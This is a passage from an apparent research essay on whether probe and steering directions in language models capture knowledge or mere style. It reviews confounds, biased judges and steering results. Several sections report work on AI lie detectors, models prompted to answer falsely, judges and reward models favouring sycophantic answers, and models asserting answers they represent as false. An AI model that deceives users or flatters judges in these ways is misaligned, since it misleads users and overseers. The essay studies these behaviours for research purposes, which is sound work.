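| Hard | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |

There are ten correct and ten incorrect answers in total, which make 100 pairs. In 81 of them, a correct answer to the easy question beats an incorrect answer to the hard one. In one pair, the correct answer to the hard question loses to the incorrect answer to the easy one. The other 18 pairs are ties, each of which counts as half. The pooled AUROC is

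(81 + 18/2) / 100 = 0.90

But all the answers to a given question have the same score, so every pair within a question is a tie and the within-question AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The score is also perfectly calibrated, since answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. It accurately measures how likely the model is to get a question right, but it can't be used to tell which answer to that question is right.

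The within-question AUROC avoids this by comparing only answers to the same question. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The paper fits a linear probe to the activation at the end of the chain of thought and tests the probe on four collections of factual questions.

The probe's confidence estimates matched accuracy much more closely than the models' stated confidence did. On EntityQuestions, a set of questions about people and things, Qwen3-14B was right 27% of the time. The average difference between confidence and accuracy was 0.529 for the model's stated confidence and 0.014 for the probe. The probe's pooled AUROC on this set was 0.913.

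Among answers to the same question, the AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. It was lower than the pooled figure on every dataset, by 0.07 to 0.24, and no better than counting how often the model gave each answer. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was therefore about as accurate as choosing the most common one. For example, Qwen's answer for the first British European City of Culture was York, with a stated confidence of 85%. The probe's score for York was lower, at 66%, but the correct answer is Glasgow.

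Identifying the better-informed persona requires a score that separates right from wrong answers to the same question. A fair comparison gives a physicist persona and a layperson persona the same questions, so a score that depends only on the question will be the same for both. A confidence score may also fail to distinguish them, because they may give different answers with equal confidence.

By this standard, Gekhman and colleagues' results are stronger evidence than most, because K compares answers only within a question. Xi and colleagues' weaker results may come partly from how they built their probe. They trained it on answers to many questions at once, which favors a probe that tracks how hard each question is, and they read the activation before the model wrote its answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on right and wrong answers to the same question and read the activation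 after the answer.

The two studies differ less, however, on choosing among a model's own answers. Gekhman and colleagues' probe chose correctly 23.7% of the time, only slightly more often than picking the most common answer (22.0%). In a similar test on TriviaQA, Armstrong and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and picked the one that scored highest along their direction. This was right 35.3% of the time, slightly less often than the model's first choice (36.0%). Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have scored 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failure to format, because they had fitted the direction to short answers and the model often wrote long, conversational ones. If they are right, the score along the direction depends on how an answer is written as well as on whether it is correct.

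## How can a direction for knowledge be told from one for style?

Well-informed people tend to use their field's technical terms, follow its conventions and state settled facts without hedging. True and false examples therefore often differ in style too, and a direction fitted to them may track either truth or style.

### How a mixed sample tilts the direction

Suppose each activation held only two numbers. The first is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is +3 for formal text and −3 for casual text, so style is the more prominent feature. Half the statements are true.

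If every true example is formal and every false one is casual, the true examples all lie at (1, 3) and the false ones at (−1, −3). The difference in means is (2, 6), which classifies all of these examples correctly with a threshold of zero. But it misclassifies a casual true example at (1, −3), which scores 2 − 18 = −16, and a formal false example at (−1, 3), which scores −2 + 18 = 16.

Now suppose that only a share p of the examples follow the pattern. The average style of the true examples is then 3p − 3(1 − p), or 3c, where c = 2p − 1. The average for the false examples is −3c, so the difference in means is (2, 6c), and a casual truth scores

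2 × 1 + 6c × (−3) = 2 − 18c

This is positive only when c is less than 1/9, which means p is less than 5/9 (about 56%). A formal falsehood has the opposite score, so the same threshold applies to it.

| Share following the pattern | Direction | Formal truth | Casual truth | Formal falsehood | Casual falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (2, 6) | 20 | −16 | 16 | −20 |
| 80% | (2, 3.6) | 12.8 | −8.8 | 8.8 | −12.8 |
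| 55% | (2, 0.6) | 3.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −3.8 |
| 50% | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

At 80%, the direction is 80% accurate on similar data and 0% accurate on the mismatched cases. The AUROC of 0.96 makes the problem even harder to see. It is that high because a casual truth, at −8.8, still ranks above the casual falsehoods, at −12.8, which make up most of the false statements.

The threshold depends on how prominent style is. If style were coded as +s or −s, a casual truth would score 2 − 2s²c, which is positive only when c is less than 1/s². With s = 1, the direction classifies the mismatched cases correctly unless every example follows the pattern. With s = 10, it misclassifies them once more than 50.5% of examples follow it.

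A logistic probe would do better at 80%, because its training data include mismatched cases from which it would learn to ignore style. At 100% there are no such cases, and the probe ends up with the same direction as the difference in means. Real activations are noisy, so even with some mismatched cases a logistic probe will usually rely on style to some extent.

### Crossing truth with style

The most direct test is to write a true and a false version of each statement in both a formal and a casual style. For example, "Water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude" becomes "yeah, water boils cooler up a mountain" in the casual style. Changing "lower" to "higher" and "cooler" to "hotter" gives the two false versions.

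Comparing the average scores of the four groups then separates two effects. The truth effect is the gap in average score between true and false statements in the same style, and the style effect is the gap between formal and casual statements that are both true or both false. For the 80% direction in the table, the truth effect is 4.0 and the style effect is 21.6. A knowledge direction should have a style effect close to zero and rank casual true statements above formal false ones.

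von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used mismatched cases to test published probes for truth, lying and deception. In one test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 and requests an answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as (13) and the incorrect one as [11], so the true answer disobeys the instruction and the false one follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, eight of the nine probes had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The ninth scored 0.956, but only because it generally pointed the wrong way. Most of the probes evidently followed obedience more than truth.

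The researchers then trained a new probe on plain facts and on yes/no questions whose prompts included an instruction to answer falsely. They supplied both answers to each question and labelled each as true or false. This probe had a perfect AUROC on the bracket test and on two others, in which the false answer was more probable or matched a character's stated belief. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers designed the training data with these confounds in mind.

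When a direction fails on mismatched cases, the model may still contain the information. In the worked example, the first number records truth perfectly, and the direction fails only because it was poorly chosen. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this point about probes trained on data where truth coincides with another label. It recommends fitting probes to mixed contexts when labelled examples exist, and reporting results for both a fixed direction and refitted ones.

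Crossing truth with style can also give false reassurance, because it only controls for the properties the researcher thought to cross. The casual versions may also be shorter or less common, for example. On Gemma 4 31B, one published probe had near-perfect AUROCs on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' confound tests, but an AUROC of only 0.171 for separating true replies from false ones during role-play. The low score must have been due to a confound that the three tests didn't cover.

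### Changing the words and keeping the facts

Writing four versions of every statement takes a lot of work, so researchers often alter existing statements automatically. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order used by the *Star Wars* character Yoda. They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to the words in a text. They fitted new probes to the altered statements, so a fall in performance could not be due to probes having been trained only on clean text.

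On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC for simple facts started at 0.96 or above and fell as the wording became more unusual. It also fell for the other models and question sets, though by very different amounts. On MMLU, the fall was about as steep for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form, so a lack of knowledge does not explain it. Translation lowered the AUROC more than its perplexity would suggest, while negation had almost no effect once the probe had been refitted.

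Haller and colleagues conclude that a model's representation of truth depends on superficial resemblance to its training text. But a typo can also garble the name a fact depends on, so the model may fail to identify what the statement is about. This could also explain why asking the model directly whether each statement was true worked less well as the wording became more unusual.

If a researcher made every statement casual, a style direction would lower all the scores by a similar amount, but the order within the casual statements could stay the same. An AUROC calculated separately for each style would miss this shift because it depends only on the order. It is therefore useful to measure how far a statement's score moves when only its wording changes, and to compare that shift with the usual gap between true and false statements.

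Rewording can also change the facts. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to automatically generate natural paraphrases that keep the meaning but differ enough in form. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite summaries of research ideas in several styles, and asked people to check 320 of the rewrites. The scientific substance survived in 93.1% of them overall, in 97.5% of simple paraphrases, and in 87.5% of versions that combined a grand vision with claims of novelty and practical importance. A change in the score is therefore more likely to reflect a change in content when the change of style is stronger.

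Another approach is to make the false statements as natural as the true ones. Azaria and Mitchell's random substitutions produced falsehoods such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) chose replacements using the model's own probabilities. They kept a fact only if the model ranked it among the most likely 10% of the possible sentences, then looked for false versions with a perplexity at most 10% higher than the true sentence's.

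With more plausible falsehoods, the average accuracy of a probe like Azaria and Mitchell's fell from 83% to 74% at the middle layer of Llama 2 7B. The drop was small for cities (92% to 89%) but large for animals (79% to 58%). Implausible falsehoods had therefore made the task easier, but most of the probe's success did not depend on them.

The results were much worse when the model had written both the true and the false statements. Servedio and colleagues asked the model each TriviaQA question ten times and kept the questions it got right about half the time, so a question's difficulty did not indicate whether a particular answer was right. Even at the best layer, probes trained on these answers averaged only 59% accuracy for Llama, and about the same for OPT-6.7b.

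This fits the weak results Xi and colleagues got when comparing answers to the same question. Ordinary test sets probably contain clues that these answers lack, and style may be one of them. But the selection also favoured questions the model was unsure about, so there may have been little knowledge for a probe to find. Some errors may also come from the labels, since GPT-4o mini judged which answers were correct.

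### How much can style predict by itself?

A probe's accuracy means little unless we know how well a classifier could do from style alone. For example, each question in the original multiple-choice version of the TruthfulQA benchmark has one correct answer and several incorrect ones, so two options that mean the same thing must both be wrong. An option that differs from all the others is often right. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner showed in the post *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) that simple rules could in theory choose the correct answer 79.6% of the time without using the question.

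The creators of TruthfulQA responded with a version that offers just two answers. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of each answer in this version:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- its number of words
- the average length of its words
- the variety of its vocabulary

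The classifier was 68.9% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.715, although it had no access to the questions or to any facts. Without the count of negations, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

This doesn't prove that a probe fitted to TruthfulQA relies on style. To test whether it does, Namjoo and colleagues collected 131 new pairs of answers about common misconceptions, in which the false answer had the longer, hedged, negative style and the true answer was a bare assertion. The classifier based on the six features got every pair wrong, as the direction in the worked example did on its mismatched cases.

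Namjoo and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers to the internal representations of nine language and embedding models. When trained on TruthfulQA, the classifier for Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in 63.4% of naturally written pairs but only 26.7% of pairs with reversed style. They then removed the TruthfulQA pairs that contributed most to the difference in style, leaving 476 of 790. A classifier trained on these was correct on 45.0% of the reversed pairs, compared with 24.2% for one trained on 476 randomly selected pairs, so the improvement did not come from having fewer examples. The improvement was significant for five of the nine models.

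A direction fitted to TruthfulQA can therefore be partly a style direction, even when it comes from a model's activations. This makes the high AUROCs that Cho and colleagues obtained on TruthfulQA weaker evidence of a knowledge direction. Style may also partly explain why Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction fitted without the questions did almost as well as one fitted with them.

Other test sets have different clues. In HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated answers, the six features gave an AUROC of 0.973, largely because the false answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. In TruthfulQA, the true answers are slightly longer than the false ones. A probe that learned to use length on one of these collections would therefore make errors on the other, which could be one reason probes often fail on datasets they weren't trained on.

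A low score from a style classifier rules out only the clues in the answer itself that the classifier uses. A more powerful classifier may detect more patterns in the wording, but it may also have factual knowledge. Namjoo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model with 4 billion parameters reached 83% accuracy on the two-choice TruthfulQA without being given the questions. Some of that accuracy could come from recognising false answers, so it does not measure style alone. Negation is also hard to classify as style or content, because "No" is often the right answer to a question about a misconception.

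### Removing a style direction

If a researcher can find a style direction, removing it should show how much a truth direction depends on it. For a style direction u of length 1, the formula is

h′ = h − (h·u)u

where h is the activation before removal and h′ the activation after it. In the worked example, pure style is the direction (0, 1). Removing it turns (1, −3) into (1, 0) and leaves the information about truth intact.

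If the researcher instead fits the style direction to the sample in which 80% of the examples follow the pattern, the direction contains some truth as well as style. Formal texts are mostly true in that sample, so subtracting the average casual activation from the average formal one gives (1.2, 6). Removing this direction leaves one dimension, on which casual truths lie at 1.57, formal truths at 0.39, and false statements at -1.57 and -0.39. Truth is still separable, but formal truths are now much closer to the boundary than they were on the truth axis, where they lay at 1.0. With noisy activations, many of them could end up on the wrong side.

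If all the true examples are in one style and all the false ones are in another, the style direction is identical to the truth direction. Removing it erases the entire difference between the true and false examples. A researcher who saw the AUROC fall to 0.5 might conclude that the truth direction had only tracked style, even though the procedure had also removed the knowledge. The style direction should therefore come from examples in which truth and style are balanced, such as formal and casual versions of the same true and false statements.

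A balanced test set also helps to detect this mistake. Style does not predict truth in such a set, so removing a pure style direction should not reduce the accuracy of a refitted probe. If accuracy falls more than it does after removing a random direction, the supposed style direction probably contained information about truth. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because style may involve many directions, just as Ying and colleagues found many for truth. A probe that stays accurate after one style direction is removed could still be using another.

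Expressions of certainty are an aspect of style that is especially hard to tell from knowledge. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations for questions they answered with many hedges and questions they answered assertively. The difference between the mean activations gave similar directions on three question sets, especially from the middle layers onwards. Adding the direction made the models' answers more hedged, and subtracting it made them more assertive.

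How certain an answer sounds does not reliably show whether the model has information about the subject. Ji, Yu and colleagues compared hedging with semantic entropy, the variation in meaning among a model's sampled answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) also found that models use the same expression of certainty at very different levels of internal confidence on different question sets. A phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" may therefore reflect a different level of confidence in a set of easy questions than in a set of hard ones.

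Wording can still help predict errors. Hedging alone predicted Llama's hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.72 on TriviaQA, but only 0.54 on NQ-Open. For Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA, hedging had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.53 for the variation in meaning. A model may hedge because it lacks information, in which case removing the direction for hedging would also remove some evidence of what the model knows. A fall in accuracy after removal therefore shows that the two directions share information. It does not show by itself whether the truth direction used style as a shortcut or the style was a consequence of knowledge.

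### True claims that conventional writing denies

True claims that most writing contradicts are a useful test because a direction that follows convention will score them low. For example, most stomach ulcers come from bacteria or painkillers, but decades of medical writing blamed stress. Such claims are best phrased as plain assertions, because if they all deny a popular belief, a probe can succeed by detecting negation, as it can on TruthfulQA.

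The model must also have learned the correct information. If it has learned the conventional error instead, a low score for the truth accurately indicates ignorance and is no evidence about style. Researchers therefore need to check first that the model gives the correct answer under ordinary conditions.

Von Klinski and colleagues did this in a related test that replaced convention with a character's outlook. They had models play 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They used only questions that the model consistently answered correctly in its usual assistant role. In the first version of the test, each true reply followed the ordinary assistant prompt and each false reply followed the character's prompt, so the prompt alone was enough to tell them apart. In the second version, both replies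 followed the character's prompt, and the true reply was the one the character would not give.

The table gives AUROCs for five probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 |
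| Plain true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| The same kind of statements, plus questions with orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Two of the probes did worse than guessing once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The performance of the last probe, which von Klinski and colleagues designed, hardly changed, although its training data contained no role-play of this kind. This is fairly strong evidence that a direction can track correct information when the context favours the opposite.

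However, the assistant was right about every question in the test, so a direction that tracked the assistant's opinions would have scored as well as one that tracked truth. Separating the two would require questions that the usual assistant gets wrong even though the model has the correct information. Those are also the questions on which a more knowledgeable persona could improve.

False claims that were once conventional wisdom, such as those Sturgeon and colleagues used, raise a similar uncertainty. A high score for one of these claims could mean that the model treats it as true, or only that it sounds like sentences that are usually true.

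### Judges who reward learned-sounding answers

If a person or another model scores the answers, a persona may score higher merely by sounding knowledgeable, and a direction fitted to those scores will then track style.

People do not reliably prefer correct answers to incorrect ones. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) analyzed human choices between pairs of answers. For questions with an objective answer, exactly one answer was correct in 23% of pairs, and people preferred it in only 74% of those pairs. A language model judged which answers were correct, so some of the choices counted as mistakes may have been right.

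In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) measured how presentation relates to preference on Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare anonymous models. They analysed 127,092 votes and adjusted for which models wrote the answers and for other features of the text. An increase of one standard deviation in the relative variety of an answer's vocabulary was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in bold text with 11.0% higher odds. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, these increases would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 54% and 53%, respectively.

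These effects are small for a single vote, but adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. The adjusted ranking did not clearly agree better with independent tests of ability. Varied vocabulary may sometimes accompany better content, so adjusting for it could remove some quality along with the bias. Removing a style direction from activations has the same problem.

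Closer inspection may not solve the problem. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to value dense answers with many references, even when the references were not clearly credible or relevant. This preference would favour an expert persona that writes at length and cites many works, whether or not its claims are right.

AI judges show some of these preferences more strongly than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models, which score answers during post-training, favoured jargon and vague statements more than people did. Language models used as judges chose sycophantic answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o disagreed with human choices between long-form answers in 419 cases, and in 248 of them it chose a longer answer over the concise one that people preferred.

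Ji, Li and colleagues tested whether AI judges could recognise a better research idea when its style changed. Four general-purpose models scored the stronger version of an idea above a weaker version in only 50.4% of comparisons. They scored a plainly written strong idea above a persuasively presented weak one in 55.4%. Ties counted as failures, so coarse scoring may partly explain this poor performance.

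A judge can also appear unbiased because it scores nearly everything the same. OpenReviewer, a specialised reviewing model, did this when given a fixed set of background papers. Its scores barely changed when the style changed, but it never scored the stronger idea higher. Instructing the general-purpose judges to consider the influence of style helped little. Adding a separate model trained to describe each text's style to the judge raised the two success rates to 75.9% and 89.9%.

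Tests therefore need checkable facts. When a question asks for a date, a quantity or the cause of a known event, a marker can compare the answer with a reliable record and ignore how it is written. For longer explanations, researchers can decide in advance which facts a correct answer must include and which common errors count against it. Otherwise, answers may earn higher marks for depth without being more accurate, as happened with the expert prompts that Xiao and colleagues used.

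A marker with an answer key may still grade vague but scholarly prose too generously. The marker should therefore face the same two-by-two test as the direction, with right and wrong answers in both formal and casual versions. A casual right answer should get the same mark as a formal right answer, and a higher mark than a formal wrong one. High agreement with people is not enough to rule out a style bias. *TruthfulQA* (2021) reports that its automatic judge matched human verdicts on 90% to 96% of answers from models not used in its training, but people may share a judge's preference for scholarly prose, and the remaining disagreements may be concentrated among casual right answers and formal wrong ones.

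## Does moving a model along the direction make it more knowledgeable?

Researchers can test a supposed knowledge direction by steering a model along it and scoring the model's answers against an answer key, ignoring tone. If the direction affects how well the model uses its information, moving activations towards the well-informed end should produce more correct answers, and moving them the other way should produce fewer.

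### Reading a property and controlling it

A direction can predict whether an answer is right without affecting which answer the model gives. Suppose an activation holds two numbers, and the later layers use only the first to choose an answer. The second tends to be high when the subject is familiar. A probe on the second number would predict well whether an answer is correct, but adding to that number would not change any answer.

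*Representation Engineering* (2023) compared several ways of finding a direction that separates more pleasant situations from less pleasant ones in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. Logistic regression gave the most accurate direction, but strengthening or weakening it barely changed what the model wrote. The difference in means did best overall. The paper therefore recommends testing whether the score predicts the property, whether adding or subtracting the direction changes behaviour, whether removing it harms performance, and whether putting it back restores performance.

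The usual formula for steering is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation, v is the direction, and α sets the strength and sign. The vector αv is the same for every question. A few thousand numbers that never change cannot supply a singer's birthplace for one question and a bus manufacturer for the next. If steering improves accuracy on a varied test, most of the information must already have been in the model.

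A fixed shift can also change many answers without improving them overall. Before a model picks an option, it computes a number for each one, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. If the layers after the steered one were linear, an option with weights w would have the logit

w·h′ = w·h + α(w·v)

The last term does not depend on the question, so steering would give option A, for example, the same bonus every time. The model would then answer some questions correctly that it had missed when A is right, and get some wrong that it had answered correctly when A is wrong. Real layers are not linear, so the effect varies between questions, but some of this constant bias may remain.

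Steering could add information, help the model pick a better answer it already represented, or only change how the model sounds. The table shows which measurements distinguish these outcomes.

| Outcome | Accuracy against an answer key | Evidence from the unsteered model | Facts too recent for its training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information is added | Rises | Neither its samples nor its activations favour the new correct answers | May improve |
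| The model picks a better answer | Rises | Its samples or activations already favour them | No change |
| The model only sounds different | No change | Not relevant | No change |

We cannot distinguish the first two outcomes from samples alone. Gekhman and colleagues found cases where a model never wrote the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but a probe still ranked that answer first. An answer that first appears after steering may therefore not be new information.

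### Layers, strengths and controls

The effect of steering depends on the layer and the strength. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose both before running the final test on new questions. For each behaviour, Raj steered every layer at strengths (α) of −1 and +1 to find where the behaviour changed most, then tried strengths from −2 to 2 at that layer and its neighbours. After fixing the layer, Raj chose the strength that had the largest effect without lowering accuracy beyond a set limit on three tests of ability, including MMLU. The best layers were about a third to halfway through the Llama and Mistral models, and about two-thirds of the way through Qwen2.5.

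The same α can produce a small push at one layer and a large one at another, so Raj also reported the size of the push relative to a typical activation. If the direction has a length of 5, α is 2 and activations have an average length of 50, the push is 2 × 5 / 50, or 20% of the average activation's length.

Any push of that size might change a model's answers, so Raj compared 109 steering settings with three controls: random directions of equal length, directions fitted after randomly swapping positive and negative examples, and random directions that disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real directions changed the probability of the target behaviour by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while all three controls had almost no effect.

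If subtracting a hallucination direction makes a model invent less, adding it should make the model invent more. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, Raj's hallucination directions had the intended effect in seven of eight cases. But when the models wrote freely, adding and subtracting both raised the average hallucination rating from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4. The free-writing test used only 24 prompts, but its result is what we would expect if a push either way disrupts the model.

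The limit on lost accuracy did not prevent losses in other abilities. Steering for the study's seven behaviours lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by an average of 10.2 points. With 64 questions per test, the fall was statistically significant in only 14 of 56 cases.

Researchers also need to count refusals separately. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) constructs a direction that researchers can add to encourage refusals or subtract to suppress them. A supposed knowledge direction may contain some of this abstention direction. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. After steering, it declines 30 of them, including 5 it had answered correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 79% (55 of 70), although it gives fewer correct answers.

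### How far the gains on TruthfulQA extend

Inference-time intervention, a method from 2023, uses a few hundred labelled examples to find directions associated with truthful answers, then shifts the model's activations along them as it writes. Users have to adjust the strength of the shift to balance truthfulness against helpfulness. *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour* (Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio, 2025) reports that the method improved results on MMLU as well as TruthfulQA, so the benefit extended beyond the popular myths that TruthfulQA tests.

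*Representation Engineering* reports larger gains from computing a separate vector for each question. The model processes each question twice, once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully. The difference between the two activations, called a contrast vector, then steers the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on TruthfulQA for two LLaMA-2 chat models.

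| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Fixed direction | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| Small set of trained weights | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Asking the model how truthful each answer is | 32.2 | 50.3 |

Steering with the contrast vector gained 16.9 and 18.1 points, compared with 3.1 and 6.5 for the fixed direction. The contrast vector can carry information about the particular question, but all of that information comes from the model itself. Asking the larger model about each answer achieved most of this gain without steering.

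The paper distinguishes a truthful model, which avoids asserting falsehoods, from an honest one, which asserts what it believes. It attributes much of the unsteered models' low score to dishonesty. If that is right, steering helped the models choose answers they already represented as true. But a direction that only favoured denying popular claims could also raise the score.

Results on ordinary knowledge questions are mixed. *Representation Engineering* trained a small set of weights, and accuracy on standard question sets also rose during training. But in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty did not improve its MMLU score. One method kept the score within about 3 points of the original, while two others lowered it by about 13 and 16 points. The method that lowered it by 16 points often changed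 neutral text that needed no correction.

### Vectors for traits and occupations

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automatic way to turn a trait such as hallucination into a direction. The system uses a description of the trait to generate some prompts that encourage it and others that discourage it, then takes the difference in means between responses with and without the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers keep the layer with the strongest steering effect and add the vector at every new token.

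Adding the hallucination vector made models make up information. Anthropic also fine-tuned models on data that gave them unwanted traits, including hallucination, and then subtracted the corresponding vectors. This reduced the traits but could lower MMLU scores. Adding the vectors during fine-tuning instead largely prevented the traits, with little or no loss of MMLU accuracy, because the training no longer had to change the model's character to fit the data. Anthropic presents this as a way to preserve ability, not to increase it. Less hallucination may only mean that a model answers "I don't know" more often.

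Steering seems to work better for dispositions than for knowledge. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires facts about them. Across all the trials, relevance ratings averaged 44.0 with steering, and 78.6 and 82.4 with two kinds of prompt.

An occupation combines a disposition with knowledge. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) computed vectors for six occupational roles by comparing activations with and without a role prompt on the same questions. The questions included some outside each role's field, so that the role's vector would not just represent that field. The vectors were stable and could distinguish a corporate lawyer from a professor of corporate law.

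Adding a vector raised the share of coherent answers that fully expressed the role by up to 22.8 points on Qwen2.5-7B, but only 7.0 on Llama-3.1-8B. At best, it matched a role prompt on Qwen, and it scored about 20 points below a role prompt on Llama. These figures measure how well the model played the role, so they don't show whether steering it to play a lawyer improved its knowledge of law.

Potertì and colleagues did measure accuracy, with more favourable results. They added vectors for 29 occupations to seven models and reported better MMLU performance in matching subjects. But they made each vector by comparing questions that a person in the occupation might ask with general requests. A "chemist" vector may therefore shift the model towards the subject of chemistry without making it imitate a chemist.

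Potertì and colleagues also chose the layer and token position that gave the highest accuracy on the same questions they used to report the result. Suppose steering changes whether 20 of 200 answers are right, with corrections and new errors equally likely. The net change then has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 questions, and the best of 100 independent settings would gain about 11 questions, or 5.6 percentage points, by chance. The real bias may be smaller, because neighbouring layers give similar results and the researchers also required that removing the direction should not improve accuracy. A test on new questions would show how much of the gain remains.

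One of their examples shows that a vector can change what a model talks about without improving its answer. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B what a black diamond symbol represents, the model wrongly called the symbol a "Heavy Large Circle". With the chemist vector, it described the symbol as a radical or functional group in a chemical reaction.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues describe another favourable result, in which Wang and colleagues (2025) steered models towards roles such as a mathematics teacher. In most settings, steering produced more correct answers to arithmetic and common-sense questions than a role prompt. Wang and colleagues steered with a selection of more interpretable features instead of the raw difference in activations. Steering could have helped by making the models work carefully, as a teacher would, without adding any mathematical facts. If role prompts lower accuracy,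 they are also an easy baseline to beat.

### When the right answer is already available

Steering is most likely to help with questions that a model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied such errors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to medical exam questions. Liu called an error "overthinking" if the model answered wrongly after a long chain of reasoning but was right in at least six of ten attempts at the same question. A linear probe distinguished these errors from correct attempts with up to 81.5% accuracy.

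Liu tried 29 steering settings on 1,273 test questions, varying the direction, layer and strength, and none reliably improved accuracy. With directions matched to the type of error, accuracy changed by −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Steering along a general direction from incorrect to correct answers lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Accuracy also did not improve in experiments on Qwen2.5-7B or on science questions from MMLU.

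Steering changed 38% to 56% of answers in the conditions Liu examined closely, so it was not too weak to matter. The answers also shifted towards one option, as the linear calculation predicts. The same code could steer refusals, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. Liu suggests that the direction for overthinking overlaps with the computation the model needs to solve the problem. Removing that direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

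Steering did not help the model produce better answers, but selecting from ten answers did improve accuracy. Taking the most common answer raised it by 7.4 points, and taking the one with the highest score from a probe that reads the model's activations raised it by 5.3.

A small neural network that edited the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers and making 104 right answers wrong. Unlike a fixed vector, it could change each activation differently. But it also had about half a million adjustable weights and learned from labelled medical answers, so some of the gain could have come from new information.

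Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, ran a similar test on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. The researchers added typos to school mathematics problems and trained a linear probe to recognise correct answers. On new problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.665, compared with 0.575 for the model's own confidence.

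If the probe's weights are u, adding αu/‖u‖² to an activation changes the probe's logit by exactly α:

u·(h + αu/‖u‖²) = u·h + α

Yadav and colleagues used this to push activations towards "correct" while the model reread an answer it had already written. The push lowered the log probability of that answer by 0.0016 per unit of strength, α. At the highest strength, α = 4, this amounts to about a 0.6% reduction in probability. Pushes of the same size in random directions raised the log probability by a smaller amount. The reduction from pushing towards "correct" was about the same whether the answer was right or wrong, and the probability of the correct answer did not clearly change.

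They then steered LLaDA while it wrote new answers to 100 problems. Accuracy changed by only 0.4 percentage points per unit of α (P = 0.33), which was indistinguishable from the effect of random directions. The paper usually defines P as the share of resampled datasets in which an effect is above zero, but 0.33 is not evidence of a gain under either that definition or the ordinary meaning of a p-value. A sample of 100 problems could miss a small improvement, but the result agrees with Liu's finding that a direction can predict correctness and affect the model without making its answers more accurate.

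### Training a persona to report what the model knows

Researchers can train a second persona to report information that a model's usual persona does not express, instead of steering the usual one. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) put an "honest persona" in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The main model answered with the adapter off. They then switched it on, inserted an instruction to review the answer, and had the honest persona write an explanation and a pass-or-fail verdict.

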